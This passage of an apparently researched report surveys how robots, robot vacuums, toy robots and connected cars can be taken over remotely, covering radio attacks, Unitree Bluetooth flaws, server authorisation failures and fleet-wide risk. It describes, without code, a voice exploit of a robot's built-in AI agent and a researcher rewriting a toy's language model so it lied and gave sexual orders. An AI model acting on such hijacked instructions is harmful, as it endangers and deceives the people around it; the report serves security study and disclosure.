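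Germany has regulated remote assistance in national law since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can deactivate its driving system. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and must put itself into a safe state instead. The American companies say they already have this kind of safeguard, but it would still depend on the vehicle detecting the danger. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, for a trial period of five years.

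### What an intruder at an assistant's desk could order

Markey warned Waymo that hostile actors could seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Judging by how the companies describe their systems in their replies, an intruder with only the assistants' normal tools could probably do much less. Neither the replies nor Markey's report documents such an attack.

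At an ordinary Waymo desk, the intruder could see through the car's cameras, answer its questions falsely and suggest bad paths. They could not press the accelerator. They also could not freely choose a target, because the cars initiate the requests and software assigns them to agents. If half of the 70 agents on duty were overseas, someone who seized all the overseas desks could give false guidance to about 35 cars at once. At 30 seconds per request, they could send up to 4,200 false answers an hour, if the cars sent that many questions. False answers like the one in Austin would probably do more harm than a suggested path into a wall, which the car is more likely to reject.

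With access to a desk on Waymo's specialist team in the United States, the intruder could also use the tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph. Agents can tell a car where to stop, too. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent directed it to the kerb.

An intruder at a Tesla desk could do more, because Tesla's staff can change a car's destination, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, in rare cases, drive it. At 10 mph, a car covers 4.5 metres a second, fast enough to injure a pedestrian or block a junction before anyone reacts. Tesla requires a physical security device for login, assigns cars to staff through its own software and limits speed and acceleration. A dishonest employee would already have the login and an assigned car. Tesla does not say whether the car would brake for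 a person if a remote driver steered towards them.

Steering a Tesla from such a desk would clearly be a remote takeover, although a slow one. A false answer to a Waymo car could misdirect it, but only if the car followed the answer. An intruder at either company would also face limits set elsewhere in that company's systems. Waymo, for example, controls which tools each account may use through systems that its agents cannot access. Someone who broke into those systems could give one account more tools than any agent is supposed to have.

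## Attacks from within radio range

A robot's antenna picks up any strong enough signal on its frequency, whoever sent it. An attacker with a transmitter therefore doesn't need a login or access to the operator's office, but does need to be within range. Bluetooth's range is usually tens of metres. Some drone controllers work over several kilometres, and an eavesdropper can receive a satellite's signal hundreds of kilometres from the robot using the link.

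### Four attacks on a radio link

Jamming means transmitting noise on the robot's frequencies so that its receiver cannot pick out the real messages. Listening in means recording what the robot and the operator's servers send each other. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and transmits it later. In a forgery, the attacker composes a new message and passes it off as genuine.

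Suppose a delivery robot unlocks its lid on command. A jammer can stop the robot from working by blocking the command, and an eavesdropper may learn where the robot is. An attacker who replays yesterday's unlock command may open the lid without being able to read the message, and one who can forge commands does not need to record one first. Replay and forgery can therefore lead to remote takeover if the message carries enough command authority.

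Encryption prevents eavesdropping and authentication prevents forgery, but neither prevents replay, because a copied message still decrypts correctly and has a valid signature. To prevent replay, the sender has to include something that changes in each message, such as a running number, and the signature has to cover it. The robot can then discard any message whose number it has already received.

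Neither protection stops jamming, because both apply to messages that the receiver has already recovered from the radio signal, and jamming prevents that recovery. What counts is how strong the two signals are when they reach the robot. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of the jamming signal J to the real signal S is:

J ÷ S = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

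If a mobile phone mast transmits 40 watts from 1,000 metres away and a jammer transmits 0.1 watts from 10 metres away, the ratio is:

J ÷ S = (0.1 ÷ 40) × (1,000 ÷ 10)² = 25

The jamming signal arrives 25 times as strong as the real one, although the jammer has only 1/400 of the mast's power. This calculation assumes similar antennas, the same frequencies and no obstacles. Engineers can make jamming harder by hopping between frequencies, spreading the signal over a wide band or using directional antennas. The attacker must then use more power or move closer, but enough noise will still drown out the signal.

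### Cellular, Wi-Fi, satellite and drone radios

The protection available on a link depends on the type of radio, and often on the settings as well.

| Link | What encryption stops | What authentication stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4G and 5G | Listening in between the robot and the mast | Most imitations of a mast or a robot's modem | Jamming; altering data on networks that do not check it |
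| Wi-Fi with WPA2 or WPA3 security | Listening in by people without the password | Replay and forgery by the same people | Jamming; forged disconnection notices on many WPA2 networks |
| Satellite | Listening in, if the provider or operator encrypts the data | Forged commands, if the robot checks who sent them | Jamming |
| Drone control radio | Listening in, on systems that encrypt | Forgery, and replay if messages are numbered | Jamming; all four attacks on unprotected systems |

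On a 4G or 5G network, the robot's SIM card and the phone company hold the same secret key and use it to prove their identities to each other. A 2G network does not prove its identity to the modem, so a modem that still accepts 2G may connect to an attacker's imitation mast. Mobile encryption also ends inside the phone company's network, and messages then travel over the internet without that protection. The robot's operator can address both problems by adding its own encryption and authentication between the robot and the servers. An attacker with an imitation mast could then block messages but not read or change them.

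On a WPA2 Wi-Fi network with a shared password, anyone who knows the password and records a robot as it joins can decrypt the robot's traffic. WPA3 prevents this. It also requires authentication for the notices that tell a device to disconnect. Many older networks leave these notices unprotected, so an attacker can disconnect a robot by forging a few of them, without jamming the signal.

Satellite providers differ in how much they encrypt, and one beam can cover a very large area, so operators have good reason to encrypt their data themselves. Drone control radios vary even more. Some commercial systems encrypt the link, while in many hobby systems the controller and drone share only an identifying number, which prevents mix-ups between neighbours but is not secret. Some drones can also check signatures on individual commands if the owner turns this on.

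Most drones also depend on navigation satellites. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have no authentication, so an attacker who forges them can misdirect a drone without interfering with its control link. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a hovering helicopter drone drop towards the ground.

### The UniPwn flaws

Setup radios are harder to protect than most links because a new robot has to accept instructions from a phone it has never communicated with. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth setup radio in Unitree's robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris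 and Finisterre, 2025) also lists a third humanoid, the R1.

Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) sorts the problems into three kinds, one of which was a shared encryption key. Unitree encrypted the setup messages but built the same key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could use it on all of them. Makris had posted the key publicly in July.

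Another flaw was a trivial identity check. The robot accepted any sender who could encrypt a fixed word with the shared key, and the word, like the key, was the same for every robot. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, concludes that the robot had in effect no authentication.

The most damaging flaw was in how the robot handled the Wi-Fi name and password it received. Its software put them into a command that ran with root access, without checking that they contained only a name and a password. An attacker could send instructions in their place, and the robot's computer would carry them out. AHA! points out that proper authentication would have stopped strangers from using this flaw but would still have let any authenticated user gain root access. The robot therefore also needed better authorisation.

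Makris and Finisterre published a proof-of-concept attack that only restarts the robot, stopping it briefly. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide software on the robot that copies its data and blocks updates. This is a reasonable inference from root access, but the published attack does not demonstrate it. Steering the robot would take further work on the software that controls its movements.

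The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company said in July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. On 7 October, AHA! found that recent updates had not fixed the command flaw.

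Unitree's competitors are not necessarily safer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. He and his colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. But when they compare it with the industry average, they credit the G1 with having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their own finding about the shared key.

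### How a flaw can spread between robots

If a flaw gives an attacker root access to a robot over Bluetooth, the attacker can install a worm, which is software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The robot's setup radio can send messages as well as receive them, so the worm can use it to search for other robots of the same kind and attack them the same way. Unlike most office computers, an infected robot can also walk or drive up to other robots.

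UniPwn met the main conditions for a worm. The key and password were the same everywhere, so an infected robot could get into the next one without help from a server. According to GCVE (2025), a database of software flaws, Unitree's models use software derived from a common codebase, which helps explain how one flaw could affect both humanoids and four-legged robots. AHA! imagines an attacker at a hostage scene or a bomb disposal operation who takes over one robot and walks it towards others to infect them. Makris was also worried about a Go2 on trial with the police in Nottinghamshire, England.

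These were predictions. GCVE's record lists the attack as not automatable, while AHA! calls the flaw "extremely viral". GCVE's rating may be more cautious because an attacker has to get physically close to the first robot, but someone would have to test several robots together to find out how well the attack spreads.

Distance would limit a worm's spread through the invented fleet of 10,000 delivery robots. Suppose that all the robots have a flaw like UniPwn, Bluetooth reaches 30 metres, and one robot needs three minutes to infect another. A robot that drives past a parked one at 5 metres a second stays in range for at most 60 metres, or 12 seconds. That is too short for an infection, so the worm would spread poorly on the street.

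A worm would spread much more easily in a depot. If 50 robots charge within range of one another, and each infected robot infects one more every three minutes, the number infected doubles every three minutes. Starting from one robot, six doublings give 64, so the whole depot could be infected in 18 minutes. A real worm would probably be slower, because some attempts would fail and several robots might attack the same neighbour. Robots that return to a different depot the next night would take the worm there, but it would not reach the other nine cities by Bluetooth unless somebody transported an infected robot.

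### UniBLEed and the key service

Almost a year later, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way into the G1 over Bluetooth, which he named UniBLEed. He published his findings on 27 August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Laflamme worked on the robot for about three months.

In this design, each G1 had its own key, which should have prevented the worst problem with UniPwn. Any nearby device could request the key without pairing, but the robot sent it encrypted, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. However, the servers did so for any logged-in Unitree account, including a free one, without checking whether the user owned that robot.

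The key gave access to the robot's Bluetooth setup functions and to the exchange that opens a live connection with the app. Laflamme could then use two further flaws. Poor checking of the Wi-Fi settings let him force the robot onto a network he controlled. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes past its reserved space into neighbouring memory, gave him root access. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), this access was to the computer that controls the robot's locomotion. He also found a separate flaw in the chatbot's file uploads, which gave root access to someone who could already reach the robot over its local network.

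Unitree handled this report much better than the one about UniPwn. Laflamme found the server flaw in May, and over the summer the company added a check that the account belonged to the robot's owner. It paid him $5,000 in rewards, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal. One advantage of central servers is that a fix there protects every robot at once, even if its owner never installs an update.

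The flaws in the robot itself were harder to fix. The Hacker News reports that on 27 August the robot still accepted the Bluetooth messages without pairing and still had the buffer overflow. Owners could also still retrieve their own robots' keys. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) adds that nobody had publicly verified that any software version fixed the problems, or established whether other Unitree models had them.

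INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes an attack that needs neither pairing nor credentials. It affects versions up to 1.5.2 of the software in the G1 EDU, the edition Laflamme studied. This description matches the attack as he found it, but after the repair to the servers, a stranger would first have had to obtain the key another way, for example by stealing the owner's login. Someone who had collected a robot's key before the repair might still have been able to use it, unless Unitree had changed the key.

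Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the robot, alter its AI models, switch off collision detection or walk it off the premises. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision could seriously injure a child. Root access to the locomotion computer makes these outcomes more plausible than root access to another part of the robot would. However, Paganini does not describe a test in which Laflamme drove the robot into anything.

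The evidence that this attack can spread from robot to robot is somewhat better than for UniPwn, because Laflamme tried it, although with only two robots in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats his claim that the attack could go from one G1 to the next "and so on indefinitely". The repair to Unitree's servers probably makes that much harder, because each robot has a different key and the servers should no longer give it to a stranger's account. An attacker with an owner's login could still spread a worm among the robots registered to that owner, because the same account could retrieve all their keys.

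### A robot that was not connected

In late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security company DARKNAVY attacked Unitree humanoids on stage at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) gives the most detailed description. The researchers spoke to an internet-connected robot and exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent to gain full control. They then used this robot to take over a second one, which had no internet connection, in less than three minutes over a short-range radio link. In the same demonstration, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

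The punch is clear evidence of remote takeover, but Fanatical Futurist does not make clear whether the first or the second robot threw it. The demonstration on the offline robot may therefore have shown only that the researchers had got into its computer. The type of radio is also unclear. Fanatical Futurist says it was NFC, the technology behind contactless payment, which works over a few centimetres. iHLS's *This Robot Attack Didn’t Need the Internet in Order to Spread* refers only to short-range wireless signals.

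The mention of NFC is probably a mistake. Qu and his colleagues gave a talk at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025. Its summary, *Skynet Starter Kit*, calls the robot's short-range links "near-field radios" and names Bluetooth and LoRa, a low-power radio technology. A journalist could easily have taken the phrase to mean NFC. The summary confirms that a nearby attacker could hijack a Unitree humanoid through these radios or local Wi-Fi. It does not mention one robot attacking another, so the evidence for that part of the GEEKCon demonstration comes from second-hand reports.

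A journalist did witness a takeover of a single robot. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that Qu gained control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter from the business news service Yicai, swinging its fist. Xiao Xuangan, another DARKNAVY researcher, explained that the attack bypasses the official controller and activates the motors directly. This demonstration is much stronger evidence of physical control than a restart or a root login, although Qiao does not specify which radio or network Qu used.

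Such flaws may stem partly from who the robots were built for. The robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Yicai that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Makers often leave remote login and low-level motor control enabled on such machines for developers' convenience, whereas car makers usually disable these functions before sale. Researchers may want them, but they are a poor fit for a robot that greets hotel visitors.

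### Demonstrations and attacks in the world

Researchers carried out all the takeovers of Unitree robots described here. AHA! and GCVE both rate the known exploitation of UniPwn as proof of concept.

The only attacks that Paganini describes are Laflamme's own tests, although Rescana's headline, *Critical Active Exploitation Alert Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Vulnerabilities*, implies that criminals were already using Laflamme's findings. Accidents can also be mistaken for attacks. Xu told Yicai about an out-of-control robot that injured a colleague's foot and a four-legged one that slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Both cases are evidence that a robot can hurt people when control fails, but Xu did not claim that anyone had hacked either machine.

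The lack of known criminal attacks is only modestly reassuring. An intruder who uses a robot to record conversations has good reason not to interfere with its movements, and the owner might never notice. Until recently, there were also few humanoids in workplaces, so criminals had little to gain from learning how to attack them.

Attackers have long jammed and intercepted robots' radio links outside the laboratory. Russian and Ukrainian forces have jammed each other's drones throughout their war. In 2009, American officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from US drones. The officials had found no sign that the militants could control the aircraft.

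### Why disconnecting a robot is not enough

Disconnecting a robot from its data centre removes the path for remote takeover through the operator's servers, but the setup radio, local Wi-Fi and any radio for a hand-held controller may all remain on. The G1 has such a controller, similar to a gamepad, and heise online's *39C3* reports that the DARKNAVY team also examined its radio module. At GEEKCon, the microphone also served as a control channel.

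UniBLEed illustrates why keeping a robot off the internet gives limited protection. The attacker requested the robot's encrypted key over Bluetooth, then sent the key to Unitree's servers over the attacker's own internet connection. As Paganini describes the attack, the robot did not need to be online for this exchange. The attacker could also use the setup radio to connect an offline robot to a Wi-Fi network of their choosing.

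A robot that never goes online cannot download software fixes, so its owner would have to install them another way or leave known flaws in place.

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. Switching off Bluetooth is difficult, and he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Manufacturers could make robots easier to secure by adding a physical switch for the setup radio, or a button that somebody must press on the robot before it accepts new settings. A worm could not press the button on a parked robot by radio, but it might be able to do so through a hijacked humanoid with working hands.

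## Taking over a fleet through the operator's servers

The robots have already connected to the operator's servers, so an intruder who gets into the servers does not have to find the robots or go near them. In 2026, security researchers reached other people's robot vacuums, talking toys and cars this way. A different weakness let them in each time, and none of the published accounts clearly shows anyone driving a stranger's machine.

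### How a server reaches a robot

Home routers and mobile phone networks usually block incoming connections, so the robot has to start the connection to the server. When it starts up, it logs in to a message service and keeps the connection open by sending a short signal at regular intervals. The server can then send a command over that connection at any time.

The message service sorts messages by address, or topic, like the broker in VDA's standard for warehouse robots. When an owner presses "start cleaning" in a phone app, the request becomes a message on that robot's command topic, and the service sends it over that robot's connection. Many services also let one program subscribe to a whole group of topics, which helps an operator monitor every robot.

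Suppose Anna owns robot 17 and Ben owns robot 42. Anna logs in with her own password, and the service authenticates her. If she asks for the telemetry from robot 42, the service should look up the owner and refuse. Without that check, she receives pictures of Ben's home.

Encryption does not prevent this, because the service decrypts the messages from Ben's robot and sends Anna a copy that she can read.

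Permission to read a topic is usually separate from permission to post to it. A badly configured service might let Anna read from every robot but send commands only to her own, so she could spy on Ben but not move his robot.

Connected cars have had the same problem with authorisation. *Hackers Could Remotely Unlock and Start Connected Cars Through SiriusXM Vulnerability* (Stumpf, 2022) describes a service that the radio company SiriusXM ran for several car brands. The service accepted a car's identification number as sufficient permission to command that car, although anyone can read the number through the windscreen. The security researcher Sam Curry confirmed that the flaw affected Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti cars. The flaw let him unlock doors, sound horns and start engines.

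### DJI's robot vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then built his own app. DroneXL (2026) reports that about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded to his app.

Azdoufal had logged in with his own robot's token, a piece of data that software presents in place of a password. According to DroneXL, DJI's message service checked that a user was genuine but did not limit which topics that user could read. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, as a result, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 machines.

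Money.bg's *Как един потребител без да иска се превърна в "Големия брат"*, a Bulgarian account, describes a live demonstration for journalists. Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 robots, which sent their serial numbers, battery levels, internet addresses and floor plans every three seconds. He could reach more than 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. He also got past the PIN codes that protected the robots' cameras and microphones.

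It is less clear whether Azdoufal could have driven all the robots. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* lists only video, sound, maps and status data from other people's machines, despite its headline. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the original report, adds that Azdoufal said he could control them remotely and had tested his access with a friend. That makes control of strangers' robots plausible, but a test with a willing friend is much narrower evidence than the list of 6,700 machines.

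DJI did not answer Azdoufal's emails reporting the problem. After journalists contacted the company, a spokeswoman said the problem had been solved, although Azdoufal was still demonstrating it. DJI later admitted that its servers had not properly validated permissions. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) dates the patches to 8 and 10 February. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the repair was still incomplete, and Azdoufal said that one remaining flaw was serious enough for journalists to withhold the details.

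According to Money.bg, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024, chased pets with them and shouted racist abuse through their loudspeakers.

### Energize Lab's talking robots

Azdoufal next examined two small robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. The Eilik is a desktop robot with four small motors that move its body and arms, according to Gulf News' *Why desktop robots are learning to show personality*. The Eiliko, which makes up most of the company's production, is a charm with a screen that people hang from their bags. It weighs 70 grams, according to RobotShop's product listing, *Energize Lab Eiliko Tiny AI Charm Bot*.

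Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that the AI for Eilik robots runs on servers in Beijing. The servers turn the owner's speech into text, pass it to Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and send back a spoken reply. This is off-board inference, although the model produces words instead of movements.

Some of these servers had no authentication, so a stranger could read messages or change settings. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* adds that many of the company's administrator passwords were on lists of the most common passwords, and that the robots downloaded updates without verifying them.

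The company had made about 171,000 robots, according to internal data that Azdoufal obtained. Owners had registered roughly 74,500 of them, and between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the servers in the past year. Cybernews counts about 8.3 million stored conversations, while TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports a figure of 13 million from The Verge's investigation.

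To test the flaws, a reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then changed the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The toy called the reporter Martha, said the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit orders.

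Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. This is a reasonable inference, because all the robots share servers that require no login, but he demonstrated the changes only on individual robots. TechSpot's headline calls the flaw a "remote takeover", which is misleading if the phrase means control of movement. The case is still relevant to larger robots, because Azdoufal replaced the AI model behind a robot without touching the robot. If the servers had controlled the robot's movements, the same flaw could have let him control those movements.

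In March 2026, before Azdoufal broke in, attackers installed malicious software on a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", the robots' basic software, but Cybernews found no evidence that they had replaced it.

Energize Lab hardly responded. The Verge tried ten email addresses over more than a month and got one vague promise and an automatic reply. Azdoufal had given the company 72 hours to act, but 42 of the 44 problems he could check remotely were still open long after that deadline. Public databases listed nine of the flaws on 15 October, the worst with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Owners could not protect themselves by changing their passwords, because the faults were in the servers.

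### Two carmakers' login servers

On 7 November 2026, Curry and Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the Australian security company Assetnote, described how they had entered the login servers of two carmakers earlier that year. They agreed not to name the companies. Both carmakers used the same commercial software to manage customer accounts, and its administration console still accepted the default password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*.

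A firewall was supposed to keep the public away from the console. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*, the firewall blocked the researchers' internet address after repeated attempts, but they got around it and ran their own code on the servers. They could then change the email address and password on any customer's account.

Unlike the flaw at DJI, this one let the researchers log in as any customer. The carmakers' other systems could therefore fail even if they correctly limited each customer to their own car.

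The researchers used a test account and logged in through the ordinary app while the car's owner stood beside the car. Shah unlocked the car, started the engine, stopped it and locked the doors again. The researchers checked each result at the car because a server can accept a command that the vehicle never carries out. The owner's app kept working throughout, and the researchers could divert its notifications, so a real victim might have noticed nothing.

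In July 2026, Shah found a separate way into the Australian systems of one of the carmakers. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the company had left administrator credentials in the Android app it gave every customer. The credentials were meant for a test system but also worked on the real one. Starting from a number plate, Shah could identify a car, take over its owner's account and unlock the car.

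Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the car researchers, too, used AI for part of their search, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Lichtenberg argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find flaws. Azdoufal's work on the Romo supports this better than the car research does, since Curry had been breaking into carmakers' systems for years.

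No published account gives the number of vehicles at risk. The flaws affected cars in the United States, Canada and Australia, and Shah told iTnews that the Australian flaw would have worked on any customer's car with remote functions turned on. The researchers tested only cars they owned or had permission to use. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the researchers reported no malicious use but did not say whether they had looked for any.

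Both carmakers fixed the default password problem about two hours after hearing of it. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah did not say in his post whether the Australian company fixed the flaw, but iTnews, which interviewed him, reports that the company did so within hours.

Starting a car's engine remotely does not make the car drive away. To steer it, an attacker would also have to reach the computers that control its movement, as researchers did with a Jeep in 2015. In the similar case from 2022, Stumpf considered it very unlikely that a thief could drive the car away without the key. Remote starting can still be dangerous, since an engine running in a closed garage produces carbon monoxide.

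### Reading, operating and moving

The three cases gave the researchers very different amounts of control over the machines.

| Case | Machines | Reading data | Operating functions | Moving the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 7,000 vacuums | Shown: status and floor plans from 6,700 robots. Reported: live video and sound | Reported: turning on microphones | Claimed for the whole group; Azdoufal said he had tested his access with a friend |
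| Energize Lab | 61,500 to 68,000 active robots | Shown: a reporter's conversation. Found: millions of stored conversations | Shown on individual robots: changing speech, memory and AI model. Inferred for the fleet | Not shown |
| Two carmakers | No published count | Shown on a test account: location, mileage and other vehicle data | Shown on test cars: locks. Shown on a US test car: starting and stopping the engine | Not shown |

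The largest counts in the table are for access to data, while the strongest evidence of physical effects comes from tests on a few machines.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

A shared server changes the risk to a fleet even if it does not change the average number of robots that an operator loses. Suppose that each of the 10,000 delivery robots in the invented fleet has a 0.1% chance of capture in a year, and that the capture of one has no effect on the others. The expected loss is:

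10,000 × 0.001 = 10 robots

The number of robots lost will vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Losing more than 20 in a year would be rare, and losing all of them would be practically impossible.

Now suppose that nobody can capture the robots individually, but they all obey one server, which has the same 0.1% chance of capture. An intruder who takes it gets every robot. The expected loss is again:

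(0.001 × 10,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 10 robots

| Result in one year | Independent robots | One shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no loss | About 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | About 0.16% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | 1 in 10^30,000 | 0.1% |

With the shared server, the operator will probably go many years without losing a robot, so a good record is weak evidence that the fleet is safe. Over ten years, the chance of losing the whole fleet at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

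The harm may also grow faster than the number of robots. Staff can collect ten stray robots over a year, but 10,000 captured at once could block streets in ten cities. The 100 remote supervisors could not steer them all, and they might lose access too if they work through the same servers.

Some real services connect far more machines than this. In an earlier project, Curry and his colleagues gained access to every device run by the vehicle-tracking company Spireon, which served more than 15 million vehicles, according to ITPro's *Research*. *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw Curry and Shah found in November 2024 that let an attacker remotely lock, unlock and start any of Subaru's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. The attacker could find a particular car with just a person's name and postcode.

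The calculation for independent robots understates the chance of losing a whole fleet, because robots in a fleet usually run identical software. A single flaw in that software can expose them all even when the servers have no flaw, as IEEE Spectrum reported about Unitree's robots. Suppose that half of each robot's 0.1% risk comes from a shared flaw that lets an attacker capture every robot. The average loss remains about 10 robots, but the chance of losing all 10,000 rises from practically zero to 0.05%.

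A flaw that many cars share may still take longer to exploit than the server they connect to. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers are at Higher* describes a flaw in an anti-theft device fitted to at least 2.2 million cars. Thieves can use it to unlock the doors over Bluetooth, but they have to go near each car. Someone with access to a carmaker's server can send commands to cars in several countries from one place.

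Separate servers make losing the whole fleet less likely only if they don't share a weakness. If the invented operator gave each of its ten cities its own server, with an independent 0.1% chance of capture, the average loss would still be 10 robots. The chance of losing at least one city's 1,000 robots would be about 1%, and losing all ten cities would be extremely unlikely. But if all ten servers had the same forgotten default password, an intruder who discovered it could enter every one. One such password gave Shah and Curry access to customer accounts at both carmakers.

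### Detection and repair from the centre

Central servers also have a security advantage. All commands pass through them, so an operator can look for patterns that no single robot could detect, such as one customer's account reading data from thousands of machines. The operator can then block that account everywhere at once.

The published cases are better evidence of quick repair than of quick detection. The carmakers' firewall blocked the researchers' address but did not keep them out, and the companies acted only after the researchers reported the flaw. They then fixed it in about two hours. Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık* reports that Subaru closed its flaw in a day and that customers of the two carmakers did not have to update their phones or cars.

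Flaws in the machines themselves can take much longer to fix. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked by a hidden security flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers at UC San Diego told Acrisure in January 2025 about the flaw in its anti-theft device. The company released new software for the device on 20 July 2026, about 18 months later. Acrisure publicly described the practical risk as low, which may partly explain the delay. In the UniBLEed case, Unitree repaired its servers while flaws in the robot remained.

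Energize Lab could have protected all its robots by fixing its own servers, but it left nearly all the known problems open. Fixing a server also does not recover floor plans that an intruder has already copied or remove malicious software that a robot has already installed. If that software stopped the robots from accepting updates, staff might have to repair them one at a time.

The two hours the carmakers needed also began when the researchers reported the flaw, not when the researchers first got in. At 5 metres per second, a robot from the invented fleet could travel 36 kilometres in two hours if its battery lasted.

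## From the connected computer to the motors

An intruder who takes over a robot's connected computer, whether through the operator's servers or from within radio range, can read whatever that computer stores. Other computers usually control the motors, so to move the robot, the intruder also has to get them to accept a command. In some robots this takes months of extra work, while in others any device on the internal network can do it.

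### Internal networks, gateways and safety controllers

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control functions such as steering, braking and opening the windows. Many of them exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared pair of wires. A CAN message has a number that identifies its subject and, in the classic version, up to eight bytes of data. It normally contains no proof of who sent it. If the parking assistant sends a message that turns the wheels, any other computer on the same wires can send an identical one, and the steering computer cannot distinguish between them.

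Engineers can reduce this risk by putting the radio and the steering on separate networks and joining them with a gateway, a computer that passes on only the types of message on an approved list. For example, a gateway could let the radio read the car's speed, so that the music gets louder on a fast road, but block everything the radio sends to the steering. This works only if an intruder cannot change the list. A gateway also cannot check whether a permitted message is genuine. In a driverless taxi it has to let destinations through, so it would let a false one through too.

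A safety controller works next to the motors. On a warehouse vehicle, a laser scanner may connect directly to a circuit that cuts the motors' power when something comes too close. The main computer plays no part in this, so an intruder with root access to it cannot switch the protection off. But the circuit responds only to what the scanner detects, so it would stop the vehicle from hitting a worker but would not prevent an intruder from sending a load to the wrong building.

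### The Jeep Cherokee attack

The best-known attack to reach a car's brakes through a mobile phone network is from 2015. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive wanted to answer carmakers' repeated objection that anyone with the physical access needed to put messages on a car's CAN bus could simply cut a cable. Critics had said this after academic researchers used such messages in 2010 to stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. The same researchers did it remotely in 2011, but did not name the car or explain the attack in detail.

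In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) compared the internal networks of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee as their target because it had many possible ways in, a simple network and several features that let computers move the car. It was also within their budget.

An attacker could get in through Uconnect, the touchscreen radio, which had its own internet connection through Sprint's mobile network. The radio's designers had mistakenly left open a port, a numbered entrance for network traffic. An attacker needed access to Sprint's network to use the port but did not need to be near the car, according to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

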